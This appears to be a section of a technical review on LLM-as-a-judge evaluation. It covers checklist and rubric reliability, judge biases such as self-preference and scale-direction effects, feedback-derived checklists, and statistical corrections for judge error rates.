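Asgari and colleagues had models look for gaps and ambiguities in checklists and revise them over four rounds, without showing them any labels. With the original hand-written lists, the judge passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Opus's revisions, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. It passed 5.6% after Haiku's revisions and 63.9% after Sonnet's. Opus had mostly added demands for remedies, raising their number from 1 to 13 across the 12 systems. When Opus had to keep the number of items the same, the pass rate fell more slowly but still dropped to 72.2%.

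The researchers also started from a version of Opus's own draft that Opus had revised once, after seeing 36 reports with their pass or fail labels and the judge's verdicts. The revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to more than 80%. Opus also added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. That question caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem the original checklist writers had not anticipated.

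Further revision without labels undid this. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every system, once describing it as "the vague completeness check", and the lists caught only 3 of the 12 omissions in one run and 1 in the other. Sonnet replaced the question with a list of problems it expected. Haiku kept the question but sometimes wrote the expected answer into it, so the judge had less reason to look. Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had each been the only item to catch some flawed report, and just 2 had helped cause the rejection of a correct one.

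The same happened on the human-labelled collections. After one round without labels, the share of good answers that passed fell from 71.4% to 46.4% on RAGTruth and from 78.4% to 54.9% on SummEdits.

Having the model write its own test cases didn't reveal the problem. The judge gave the verdict the model intended on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports, but with the checklist it still rejected 94% of the real correct reports. The model had put remedies in the test reports it meant to pass, so its tests contained the same mistake as its checklist.

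Allowing only deletions and mergers was much safer. It did no harm on the cloud reports and little on RAGTruth, but it lost 8 points on good summaries in SummEdits, where merging produced longer items. The best automatic safeguard protected items that came from people or labels and blocked new items that had received any blame, which kept nine of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality. Claude models did all the writing, revising and judging, so other models might add different requirements.

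Qian and colleagues' results suggest that careful wording isn't enough with other models either. On 750 difficult pairs, instructing a model to write valid, discriminating items raised accuracy only from 48.1% to 48.4%, averaged over two judges. Adding a test of proposed revisions on six sample answers of varying quality raised it to 49.9%, which is still a small gain. The sample answers weren't sufficient by themselves, because when the researchers chose revisions only by how well they separated the samples and how consistently judges applied them, 18% of the chosen items no longer fitted the task.

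### Does the verdict follow the item?

All this assumes that the judge checks the answer against each item. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a classifier to predict the judge's yes or no from the item's wording alone. The classifier did better than chance on medical items written by clinicians and on items about research questions.

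Even a good judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because most answers will meet an easy requirement and miss an obscure one. The researchers' second test is more worrying. A model wrote one answer that met a checklist item and another that violated it, and the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the item instead, the verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the altered texts, and some may not have been true opposites despite a manual check.

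Stronger judges seem to follow the checklist items more closely. In the cloud test, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 agreed with one another on 97% to 98% of 4,806 item decisions, and the hand-written items separated nearly all the correct reports from the flawed ones.

The judge's reply to one checklist item can also depend on the other items in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging each item in a separate prompt with judging them all together. On medical conversations with up to ten items, Qwen3 32B gave the same reply both ways for 88.7% of items. All the replies matched in only 36% of conversations, close to the 30% expected if changes occurred independently across ten items (0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30). Random variation between runs can't explain the changes, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the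 time.

Adding items to a shared prompt made the scores differ more from those given when each item had its own prompt. On scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3 32B's average difference rose from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. Shuffling the items or adding irrelevant ones also changed the scores.

Training the judges to give the same reply whether they judged items together or separately made them more consistent. On the scientific answers, the share for which Qwen3 8B gave identical scores on every item rose from 22% to 59%. But greater consistency didn't always bring greater accuracy. On the medical conversations, the same model's agreement with GPT-4.1 when judging items together fell from 77.3% to 73.1% after similar training. Before training, its agreement was lower when it judged items separately (72.9%), so seeing related items may sometimes help.

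Asgari and colleagues found almost no interference between checklist items for Sonnet 5.5. Moving an item to a shorter or longer checklist changed 2.1% to 3.5% of its replies, while repeating the same test changed up to 3.2%. Whether separate prompts are worthwhile therefore depends on the judge.

Scores have another weakness. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, with the descriptions otherwise unchanged. They converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6. A judge that followed the descriptions would end up with the same score as before, apart from the variation that appears when it repeats any test. These are the results for three of their seven judges on news summaries:

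| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 points |

Most of GPT-5.4's changes also occur without a reversal, although it looks as robust as Gemma in the third column. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. It affected six of the judges least on factual consistency, which they could check against the article, and most on coherence or relevance.

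Averaging the scores from both directions brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, at twice the cost. Kim and colleagues didn't test yes/no verdicts. Yes/no items have no numbers to reverse, but they can still be phrased as faults ("is too long") or virtues ("is short enough"). *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and found that rephrasing the same request reduced agreement on all four, beyond each judge's ordinary variation. The drop was by far the largest on the task with graded scores.

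### Length and self-preference under a checklist

Two studies seem to conflict on whether a checklist removes the older biases. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no sign that judges preferred longer answers or answers from their own model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even when every item had an objectively correct verdict.

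Lin used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. Lin gave the judges the official answer where one existed, and usually the examiners' marking criteria. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers 87.4% of the marks and Sonnet's answers 88.6%. Sonnet's judges gave Luna's answers 86.1% and Sonnet's answers 86.4%. Sonnet's lead was therefore smaller when Sonnet was the judge, whereas it should have been larger if each family favoured itself.

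The evidence on length is weaker. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but earned almost the same average mark, which Lin takes as a sign that length brought no advantage. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, perhaps because they covered more of the criteria. But the averages would also be similar if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse but the judge gave them extra credit for length. No human marked the answers, so the experiment can't exclude this.

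The judges' agreement seems to have depended mostly on the official answers. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the marking criteria but kept any official answer, and the judges agreed about as well as before (0.888 against 0.880, where 1 means that scores depend only on the answer being marked). When Lin removed the official answers too, agreement fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7 points.

Pombal and colleagues used a more sensitive measure. They took only the items that an answer had truly failed and counted how often the judge passed them anyway. They then divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by the rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

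| Judge | Simple instructions (IFEval) | Programming tests (LiveCodeBench) | Medical advice (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

A program can check IFEval's items, such as "no commas", and most judges' ratios there were not clearly different from 1. LiveCodeBench's items are objective too, but a judge has to trace a program without running it to tell whether it will pass a given test. GPT-5's ratio of 20 may not reflect favouritism, because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program could easily misunderstand it again as the judge. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. General difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole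 effect, but misunderstandings peculiar to GPT-5 still could.

HealthBench's items are more subjective. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4 to 5 points out of 100 relative to how it treated other models, and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by almost 11. These scores were compared with the majority vote of five judge models, not of doctors. Self-preference was stronger for items phrased as faults or about communication or emergency referrals, and weaker for items about following instructions. It also grew with answer length on HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, perhaps because longer answers are harder to check.

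The type of item accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. The judge can compare the text it is grading with an official answer if the prompt includes one. Otherwise it has to solve the problem itself or decide what good communication is, and its own habits have more influence. Kim and colleagues' results on scale direction follow a similar pattern.

The choice of measure probably matters as well. Lin's answers earned about 87% of the marks, which left only 13% to award wrongly. Suppose a judge wrongly awarded 10% of the missing marks to other models' answers and 15% to its own, a ratio of 1.5. Its own average would rise relative to the others' by 0.05 × 13, or 0.65 of a percentage point. A bias of that size could easily go undetected in Lin's small sample.

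A checklist appears to reduce self-preference compared with choosing between two answers. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues gave the judges the same items in both formats, and self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison. But scoring item by item did not clearly improve on a single direct score. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of five model families cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4, so some of the bias remained.

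### Turning complaints into items

A model that summarises user feedback is in much the same position as Opus was when it wrote checklists for the cloud systems. It has some evidence of what the user wants and can fill in the rest from its own idea of a good answer. The applicant complained about length and flattery, but a summary might add that the letter should open strongly and show enthusiasm for the role. Both additions would look reasonable to anyone reviewing the list.

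The *WildFeedback* judge gives one overall verdict, so an invented checklist item only shifts that verdict somewhat toward the model's preferences. If every item had to pass, that item alone could make the judge reject the letter the applicant would have sent. Storing each item with the user's words that support it makes invented items easier to spot. It also gives a reason to keep the 200-word limit if a later revision would remove it as too rigid.

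Complaints alone can't show that a checklist is too strict, because they cover only answers the user rejected. Opus's twelve items caught every flawed report, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that included only flawed reports. The test also needs answers that the same user accepted. Asgari and colleagues used a single pass-or-fail label for each report, so a thumbs-up or the applicant's decision to send a letter could serve the same purpose, though less reliably.

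## Testing checklists and judges against the users themselves

In most of these experiments, hired raters, experts or the researchers decided which answers were good. A few studies instead compare checklists and judges with what a product's users wrote about it, how they rated it, or what they said in interviews.

### A checklist from clinicians' comments

An AI medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, turned clinicians' comments on such notes into a single checklist for all of them. They had comments and ratings of one to five stars from about 22,000 consultations. They concentrated on the "assessment and plan", the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and the planned tests and treatments. About 7,700 comments concerned this part, and the researchers reduced them to 25 yes/no questions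 in four steps:

1. GPT-4o read the comments in eight batches and wrote 97 questions, worded so that "yes" always meant a better note.
2. Software compared the questions' meanings and grouped those with a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. GPT-4o merged each group into one question. Another model removed questions that didn't apply to every consultation or that required another part of the note. This left 50.
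3. For each question, a model took ten notes that passed and rewrote them so that they should fail, for instance by changing "she" to "he" for a question about pronouns. The researchers dropped any question on which the judge failed fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes, which left 40.
4. A search program looked for the set of questions with the best balance of coverage, diversity and length.

The program gave each possible set of k questions a score:

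Score(k) = αC + (1 − α)D − λk

C is coverage, the share of comments that at least one question addresses, as classified by a model. D is diversity, which is 1 minus the average overlap between questions. The overlap between two questions is the number of comments that both address divided by the number that either addresses. If one question addresses 100 comments, another addresses 80, and 30 of those comments are addressed by both, the overlap is 30/150, or 0.2.

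Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.5, so coverage and diversity counted equally, and λ to 0.0005. If diversity stayed the same, an extra question therefore had to raise coverage by 0.1 percentage points, or about eight comments, to be worth including. A set of 25 questions scored highest.

The third step tests for false accepts but not for false rejects. A question that wrongly fails most good notes can still get a perfect score if ten notes pass it and the judge fails the rewritten versions. The overly strict items that Opus wrote for the cloud systems could have passed this test. Nobody checked whether the rewritten notes deserved to fail.

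### How much the comments added

For comparison, GPT-4o wrote ten questions without seeing any comments.

| Measure | Ten questions, no feedback | 25 questions from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of comments | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Diversity | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Accuracy in predicting star ratings | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average share of rewritten notes failed | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Significantly higher scores for preferred notes | No | Yes |

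The two lists differ only slightly in coverage, even though the researchers chose the 25 questions partly for coverage. With the published weights, the selection formula gives the longer list a score of 0.940 and the shorter one 0.933.

The lists differ more in the kinds of questions they contain. GPT-4o's own questions are mostly about what to include, such as the risks and benefits of treatment and the patient's understanding of the plan. The feedback list also has questions about what to leave out, including duplicate statements, irrelevant details and material repeated from the patient's history. Clinicians who read these notes evidently care about clutter, which GPT-4o's own questions don't cover. The coverage figure barely reflects this difference because a comment counts as covered if the model judges that any question addresses it.

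A test with deliberately damaged notes supports this reading. When the researchers repeated sentences or shuffled them within a section, scores on the feedback list fell, while scores on the other list didn't change significantly. Across all types of damage, the average drop was 2.30 for the feedback list and 0.91 for the other, but the paper doesn't give the unit. If these figures are numbers of questions, both drops equal about 9% of the list's length (2.30/25 and 0.91/10), so the feedback list was no more sensitive relative to its length.

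The prediction of star ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical model predicted whether a clinician had given one star or five using only a list of which checklist questions the clinician's comment related to, not the note itself. A comment about duplicate statements, for example, is probably a complaint. The result shows that the feedback questions sort comments into topics that better predict the rating, but not that a note which passes them will get more stars. There were 1,113 one-star ratings and 680 five-star ratings, so always guessing one star would be right 62% of the time, the same accuracy as with the checklist written without feedback.

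The last comparison did use notes, in 109 pairs for which at least two clinical experts at the company had agreed on the better version. The preferred notes scored significantly higher on the feedback list, but not on the other list. These experts weren't the clinicians who had used the scribe, and the researchers don't report how often the preferred note had the higher score.

They also didn't test whether the two lists differed from each other. One result can be significant and another not, even when they are almost the same. The longer list has an advantage here too, because errors on single questions average out. If the questions in both lists were equally good and their errors independent, going from 10 to 25 questions would multiply the test statistic by √2.5, or about 1.6. A statistic of 1.3, well short of significance, would become 2.06, just past the usual threshold of 1.98. A fairer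 comparison would have had GPT-4o write 25 questions without feedback.

### Predicting what one reader will dislike

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested their system, MyScholarQA, with real users. MyScholarQA infers a scientist's profile from papers the scientist has chosen, suggests ways to adapt a research report to that profile, and then writes the report. The system had already scored well with an LLM judge in tests with simulated users. For instance, the judge rated 97.1% of the statements in the profiles as consistent with the papers they cited.

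The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 profile statements, suggestions and report passages they judged. From their objections, the researchers identified nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. Some profile statements were accurate but would fit almost anyone in the field, such as one about listing a paper's contributions. Some suggestions were so specific that following them would have left out useful material.

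The researchers then tested whether four LLM judges could predict the participants' verdicts. For each kind of error, they matched every output that a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked. The judges received a definition of the error, six worked examples and the same background information as the user. None did significantly better than always answering "liked", which is right two-thirds of the time. Using fewer examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

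A judge can fail this test even if it distinguishes liked from disliked outputs better than chance. If it recognised 60% of the disliked outputs and 65% of the liked ones, its accuracy would be (0.60 + 2 × 0.65)/3, or 63%, which is below the 67% baseline. The samples were also small. Users disliked about 280 outputs in all, so most kinds of error had a few dozen examples at best. With 30 disliked outputs and 60 liked ones, a judge would need to be right about three-quarters of the time to beat the baseline clearly, and the researchers' correction for multiple tests increased the accuracy required. Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that another prompt, or a model trained on more user data, might do better.

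Even so, the result is a problem for checklists based on what users complain about in general. The nine kinds of error came from these same users, and the judges received them one at a time, much like checklist items. But a judge that knows people object to overly narrow suggestions still has to work out what a particular scientist would find too narrow. To do that, the judges had only the scientist's papers and profile, not earlier complaints, so the study doesn't show how much a person's own feedback would have helped.

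Such tests with real users are rare. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation at a leading language-technology conference in 2025 included one.

Users' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six GPT and Claude models after reading a description that presented it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. People who read the flattering description started with a higher opinion of the model, and after three tasks the difference was smaller but still there. Changes in people's opinions had no clear relation to the quality of the work they produced. The changes depended much more on whether the model had met expectations and how confident people felt using it.

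GPT-5 graded that work, and its grades may have missed some of what users valued, which could partly explain the missing relation. However, its scores agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. A star rating may therefore partly reflect the advertising. A written complaint that names a fault is probably safer to rely on, because someone can check whether the fault is there.

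### Checklists from shopping histories

Purchases are another record of what a person wants. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI shopping assistants from the Amazon histories of people who had each written at least 100 reviews. GPT-5 mini read a shopper's purchases and reviews of one type of product, such as headphones, and wrote a checklist of about 20 items covering brand, price, other buyers' reviews, function, appearance, and delivery or seller. A judge then checked an assistant's recommended products against the list.

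To find out whether the checklists matched the shoppers' tastes, the researchers took two products from the same person's history, one with a high rating and one with a low rating. GPT-5 mini had to pick the one the shopper preferred, using one of four descriptions of that person:

| What the model knew about the shopper | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A search query | 54% |
| The purchase history | 70% |
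| A summary of the shopper's preferences | 78% |
| The checklist | 81% |

The shoppers' own ratings are a better test than a hired rater's opinion, since the shoppers had bought the products. With 250 pairs, the checklist's lead over the purchase history is too large to attribute to chance, but its lead over the summary is about seven pairs and could easily be noise. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a model condense the history first. Splitting the result into separate items adds little, if anything.

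The figure of 81% may be too high, because Kim, Heo and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the two test products from the history GPT-5 mini used to write the checklist. If a shopper had returned a pair of headphones because they pinched, the checklist might include "does not pinch", and the model would then recognise those headphones. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by building each user's profile from 80% of the ratings and having the model judge the items in the remaining 20%. It compares the model's scores with the users' ratings and checks whether both rank recommendation systems in the same order.

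In a separate test, two people checked 50 recommended products against the shoppers' checklists. The judge's agreement with them (kappa = 0.73) was close to their agreement with each other (0.77). Agreement with them fell to 0.44 when the judge worked from the web address and screenshots without the product details that another model had extracted. This shows that the judge can apply the checklist items if it has the necessary facts. The two people weren't the shoppers, so they couldn't say whether the items were right.

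### Criteria that change during grading

A checklist made from last month's complaints may no longer match what the user wants. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners develop criteria with a tool called EvalGen. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best fits those marks.

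The practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets, and many changed their standards as they went. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they discover some of those criteria only while grading.

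Drift also makes the labels unreliable. One participant twice marked an answer bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people happen to see. Their sessions were too short to test this, since participants had only up to 40 minutes with an unfamiliar task. Some of the changes in their criteria may have been ordinary learning that would stop after a few days.

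In a longer study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other AI-written ideas. Agreement between the two ratings was moderate (0.59, where 1 means identical ratings), but the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility hardly changed. A list of what someone cares about may therefore stay accurate for longer than a record of which answers they passed.

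The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, while individual ratings moved up and down by much more. That looks more like inconsistency than a shift in standards, so "drift" may be too strong a word. As with the experts' scores on InFoBench, this noise limits how closely even a perfect judge could match a single rating. If the errors are independent, the highest correlation it could reach here is about 0.77.

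Zhang, Wang and Chen also adjusted an LLM judge to fit the first ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. The average of those changes is uncertain by more than half a point either way, so the correction could have hidden a small real gain.

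If criteria change, users need a way to edit them. In *iRULER*, users write a rubric with several levels for each criterion, apply it to a text, and then revise it. Six people tried the whole process and revised their rubrics about twice on average before they were satisfied. One noticed that the criterion for organisation was also prompting changes to grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another said that using a new rubric straight away helped "spot flaws", but found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that these revisions brought the judge's verdicts closer to what the users wanted.

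A larger experiment had 36 people write rubrics from scratch with one of three kinds of help. Rubrics by those who used the full system, with explanations and suggested revisions, averaged 86.3 out of 100 for quality, compared with 79.7 and 78.4 for the other two groups. But a language model gave these scores, using the same definition of a good rubric that had guided the participants' revisions. The lead was similar when the model scored without that definition (83.1 against 77.4 and 76.8). Neither score measures whether a rubric reflects what its author cares about. The system can also suggest criteria and write the descriptions, so a rubric that the user has approved may still reflect many of the model's preferences.

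*iRULER* compared its judge with two English tutors, who graded 96 revised essays. The judge's agreement with them was 0.88 when it had a rubric and 0.76 when it didn't, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences less than large ones. The tutors had graded with that same rubric, which came from a published scale for learners of English, so it is unsurprising that the rubric helped. The result is little evidence about rubrics that users write for themselves.

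### One person's wishes and the average user's

Two people can agree on the wording of a criterion and still want different things. Everyone in the EvalGen study had a rule against extracting hashtags as names. One participant wanted "#Nike" to produce nothing, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which only checked whether the output contained a hashtag symbol, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

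A checklist for the average user can't satisfy both of them, and it can also rank products wrongly. Suppose 70 of 100 job applicants want a cover letter of under 200 words and the other 30 want a full account of their experience. Model A writes short letters for everyone. Model B finds out what each applicant wants and delivers it. These are the shares of letters that pass on length:

| Checklist | Model A | Model B |
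|---|---|---|
| The majority's limit of 200 words for everyone | 100% | 70% |
| Each applicant's own preference | 70% | 100% |

The shared checklist ranks the less useful model first because it counts every long letter as a failure, even when the applicant asked for one. More feedback wouldn't fix this, because it would only confirm that most applicants prefer short letters.

The clinical checklist is shared in this way, and so are the typical preferences selected for WildFeedback's test. Shared lists make sense when an organisation needs one standard, or when a product can't know who is using it. Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping comments by medical specialty in future. This would be a step towards individual lists, since a surgeon and a psychiatrist may want different notes, but two surgeons may also differ in what they want.

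Individual checklists need more evidence about each person. The clinical list was based on 7,700 comments, so one clinician's careless remark would have little effect on it, but the same remark could become an item on a personal list. The shoppers in *AgenticShop* had each written at least 100 reviews, while the job applicant has complained about one letter. A checklist for someone like that could start with what most applicants want and be changed wherever the applicant has said something different.

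## Estimating a judge's errors and correcting for them

Researchers can still get a usable pass rate from a judge that makes mistakes if they know how often it makes each kind of error. Measuring those error rates requires some human-labelled answers, and the methods below differ mainly in how they use the labels.

### Correcting a pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. If half of all answers are good, this judge passes 90% of the good half and 30% of the bad half, or 60% overall. Judging more answers brings the result closer to 60%, not to the true rate of 50%. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was close to 75%, where the two kinds of mistake cancel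 out.

The correction takes two lines of algebra. Let t be the true pass rate, a the false-accept rate (the share of bad answers that the judge passes) and r the false-reject rate (the share of good answers that it fails). The judge passes 1 − r of the good answers and a of the bad ones:

observed rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a = a + t(1 − a − r)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

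Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It works only if the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. If the judge passes everything, its verdicts contain no information and the formula is undefined, since a is 1, r is 0 and the denominator is zero.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured both error rates for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhu assembled 210 short science answers from parts, so the correct verdict on each of the ten checklist items was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, Haiku passed 10.4% of the items that an answer had missed and failed 0.1% of those it had met. If this judge passes 80% of items on a new set of answers, the corrected rate is

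(0.80 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104 − 0.001) ≈ 77.8%

The false-accept rate has a 95% interval from 5.5% to 15.5%. The corrected rate would be 78.9% at the lower limit and 76.4% at the upper limit.

These error rates are for single items, so researchers can't use them to correct the share of whole answers that pass a checklist. Suppose every item must pass and the judge's errors are independent. An answer that misses one item then has about a 10% chance of passing, and an answer that misses two has about a 1% chance. The false-accept rate for whole answers therefore depends on how many items the bad answers miss, and researchers have to measure it separately.

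### What the correction costs

Dividing by 1 − a − r also magnifies the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, whose square root is the standard error:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − a − r)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people have labelled. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term.

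For the simulated judge, with a true pass rate of 50% and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points even with unlimited judging. If the researcher ignored the judge and calculated the pass rate from 200 randomly chosen labelled answers, the margin would be ±7 points.

The correction is worthwhile only if the judge is accurate enough. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time. A judge with 95% accuracy is worth using when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

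They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six older chatbots in the Arena, and set aside a tenth of the human votes to measure the model's errors. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish similar models.

### When error rates differ between models

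A researcher comparing two models might measure the judge's errors once, on a mixture of their answers, and apply the same correction to both. Suppose models A and B write good letters equally often, but B's bad letters are more polished, so the judge passes more of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| False-accept rate | 10% | 30% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 5% |
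| Observed pass rate | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| Corrected with average error rates (20% and 5%) | 66% | 74% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 70% | 70% |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widens a false gap from 6 points to 8. This correction cannot change which model ranks higher, because it applies the same increasing linear function to both observed rates. Fixing a wrong ranking requires separate error rates for each model, which have to be estimated from labelled answers from that model.

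A judge's errors can even reverse the ranking of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes/no questions when every tested model is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model X gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and Model Y gets them right plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. X matches the judge's answer on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, while Y matches it on 85. A researcher who uses the judge's answers as the answer key will therefore score X at 95% and Y at 85%.

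High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If a judge's agreement rate is g, its bias for a particular model can be as large as 1 − g in either direction. At 85% agreement, the judge is therefore guaranteed to order two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart. Real judges will usually do better than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to confirm it.

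*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone, however many there are, can't separate the effect of quality on a preference from the effect of a feature such as length. That separation depends on assumptions built into the statistical model, which a few trusted labels can test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that lets error rates vary between groups of answers. People can also write text that a judge rates highly even though it has no merit, and error rates measured on ordinary answers won't hold for it.

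### Combining human labels with judge scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating the two error rates. People label a small random sample, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set:

estimate = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge − human) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 cover letters. The applicants label 200 others, chosen at random from the same source, and accept 150. The judge passes 162 of the 200, because it wrongly passes 16 and wrongly fails 4. Its pass rate on these letters is 12 in 200, or 6 points, too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 74%.

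The standard error comes from the same two parts:

√[variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N]

where n is the number of labelled letters and N the number in the large set. The margin here is ±4.4 points, compared with ±6.0 for the 200 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 375 labels.

The method makes no assumption about how accurate or biased the judge is. Its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source, and a team can easily break this assumption by labelling the answers that drew complaints. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests methods for small samples by revealing a random 5% to 40% of the human labels, so its tests don't cover answers chosen for labelling because they drew complaints.

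The two corrections give different results when the share of good answers changes. If the 200 labelled letters had come from an older test in which only half were good, the same judge would have looked too generous by about 15 points, and the prediction-powered estimate would have fallen to 65%. The error-rate formula would still have given 73%, because it uses separate error rates for good and bad letters. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it fails if the judge's error rate on bad letters differs between the old and new sets.

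A poor judge can make the prediction-powered estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the judge's scores. The weight approaches zero when the scores are uninformative.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues worked out how many human labels a judge can save. They express the gain as the number of labels that would give the same precision without the judge, divided by the number actually used. The largest possible gain is

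1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half, and the gain at most two, under these conditions:

- People and the judge both score every answer as 0 or 1.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples.
- The answers are a random sample, and the method uses only their scores, not the content of the requests.
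- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the tested model earns a 1.

They use the last condition to describe a judge that is no better than the model it grades. In the cover-letter example, the judge agrees with the applicants on 90% of letters while only 75% are good, so the limit doesn't apply, and the largest gain is slightly above two. Suppose a better model writes 190 good letters out of 200. The judge still makes 20 mistakes, wrongly passing 4 letters and wrongly failing 16. Of the 22 letters it fails, 16 are good, so its verdicts are little help in finding the bad ones. The largest gain is now 1.15, so 200 labels plus any number of judge scores are worth about 230 labels.

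With random labels and unlimited judging, the formulas above make the variance of the error-rate correction (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of the human labels alone, so the correction helps only if ρ² exceeds one half. Under Dorner and colleagues' conditions, a researcher would therefore do at least as well to ignore the judge and use only the human labels.

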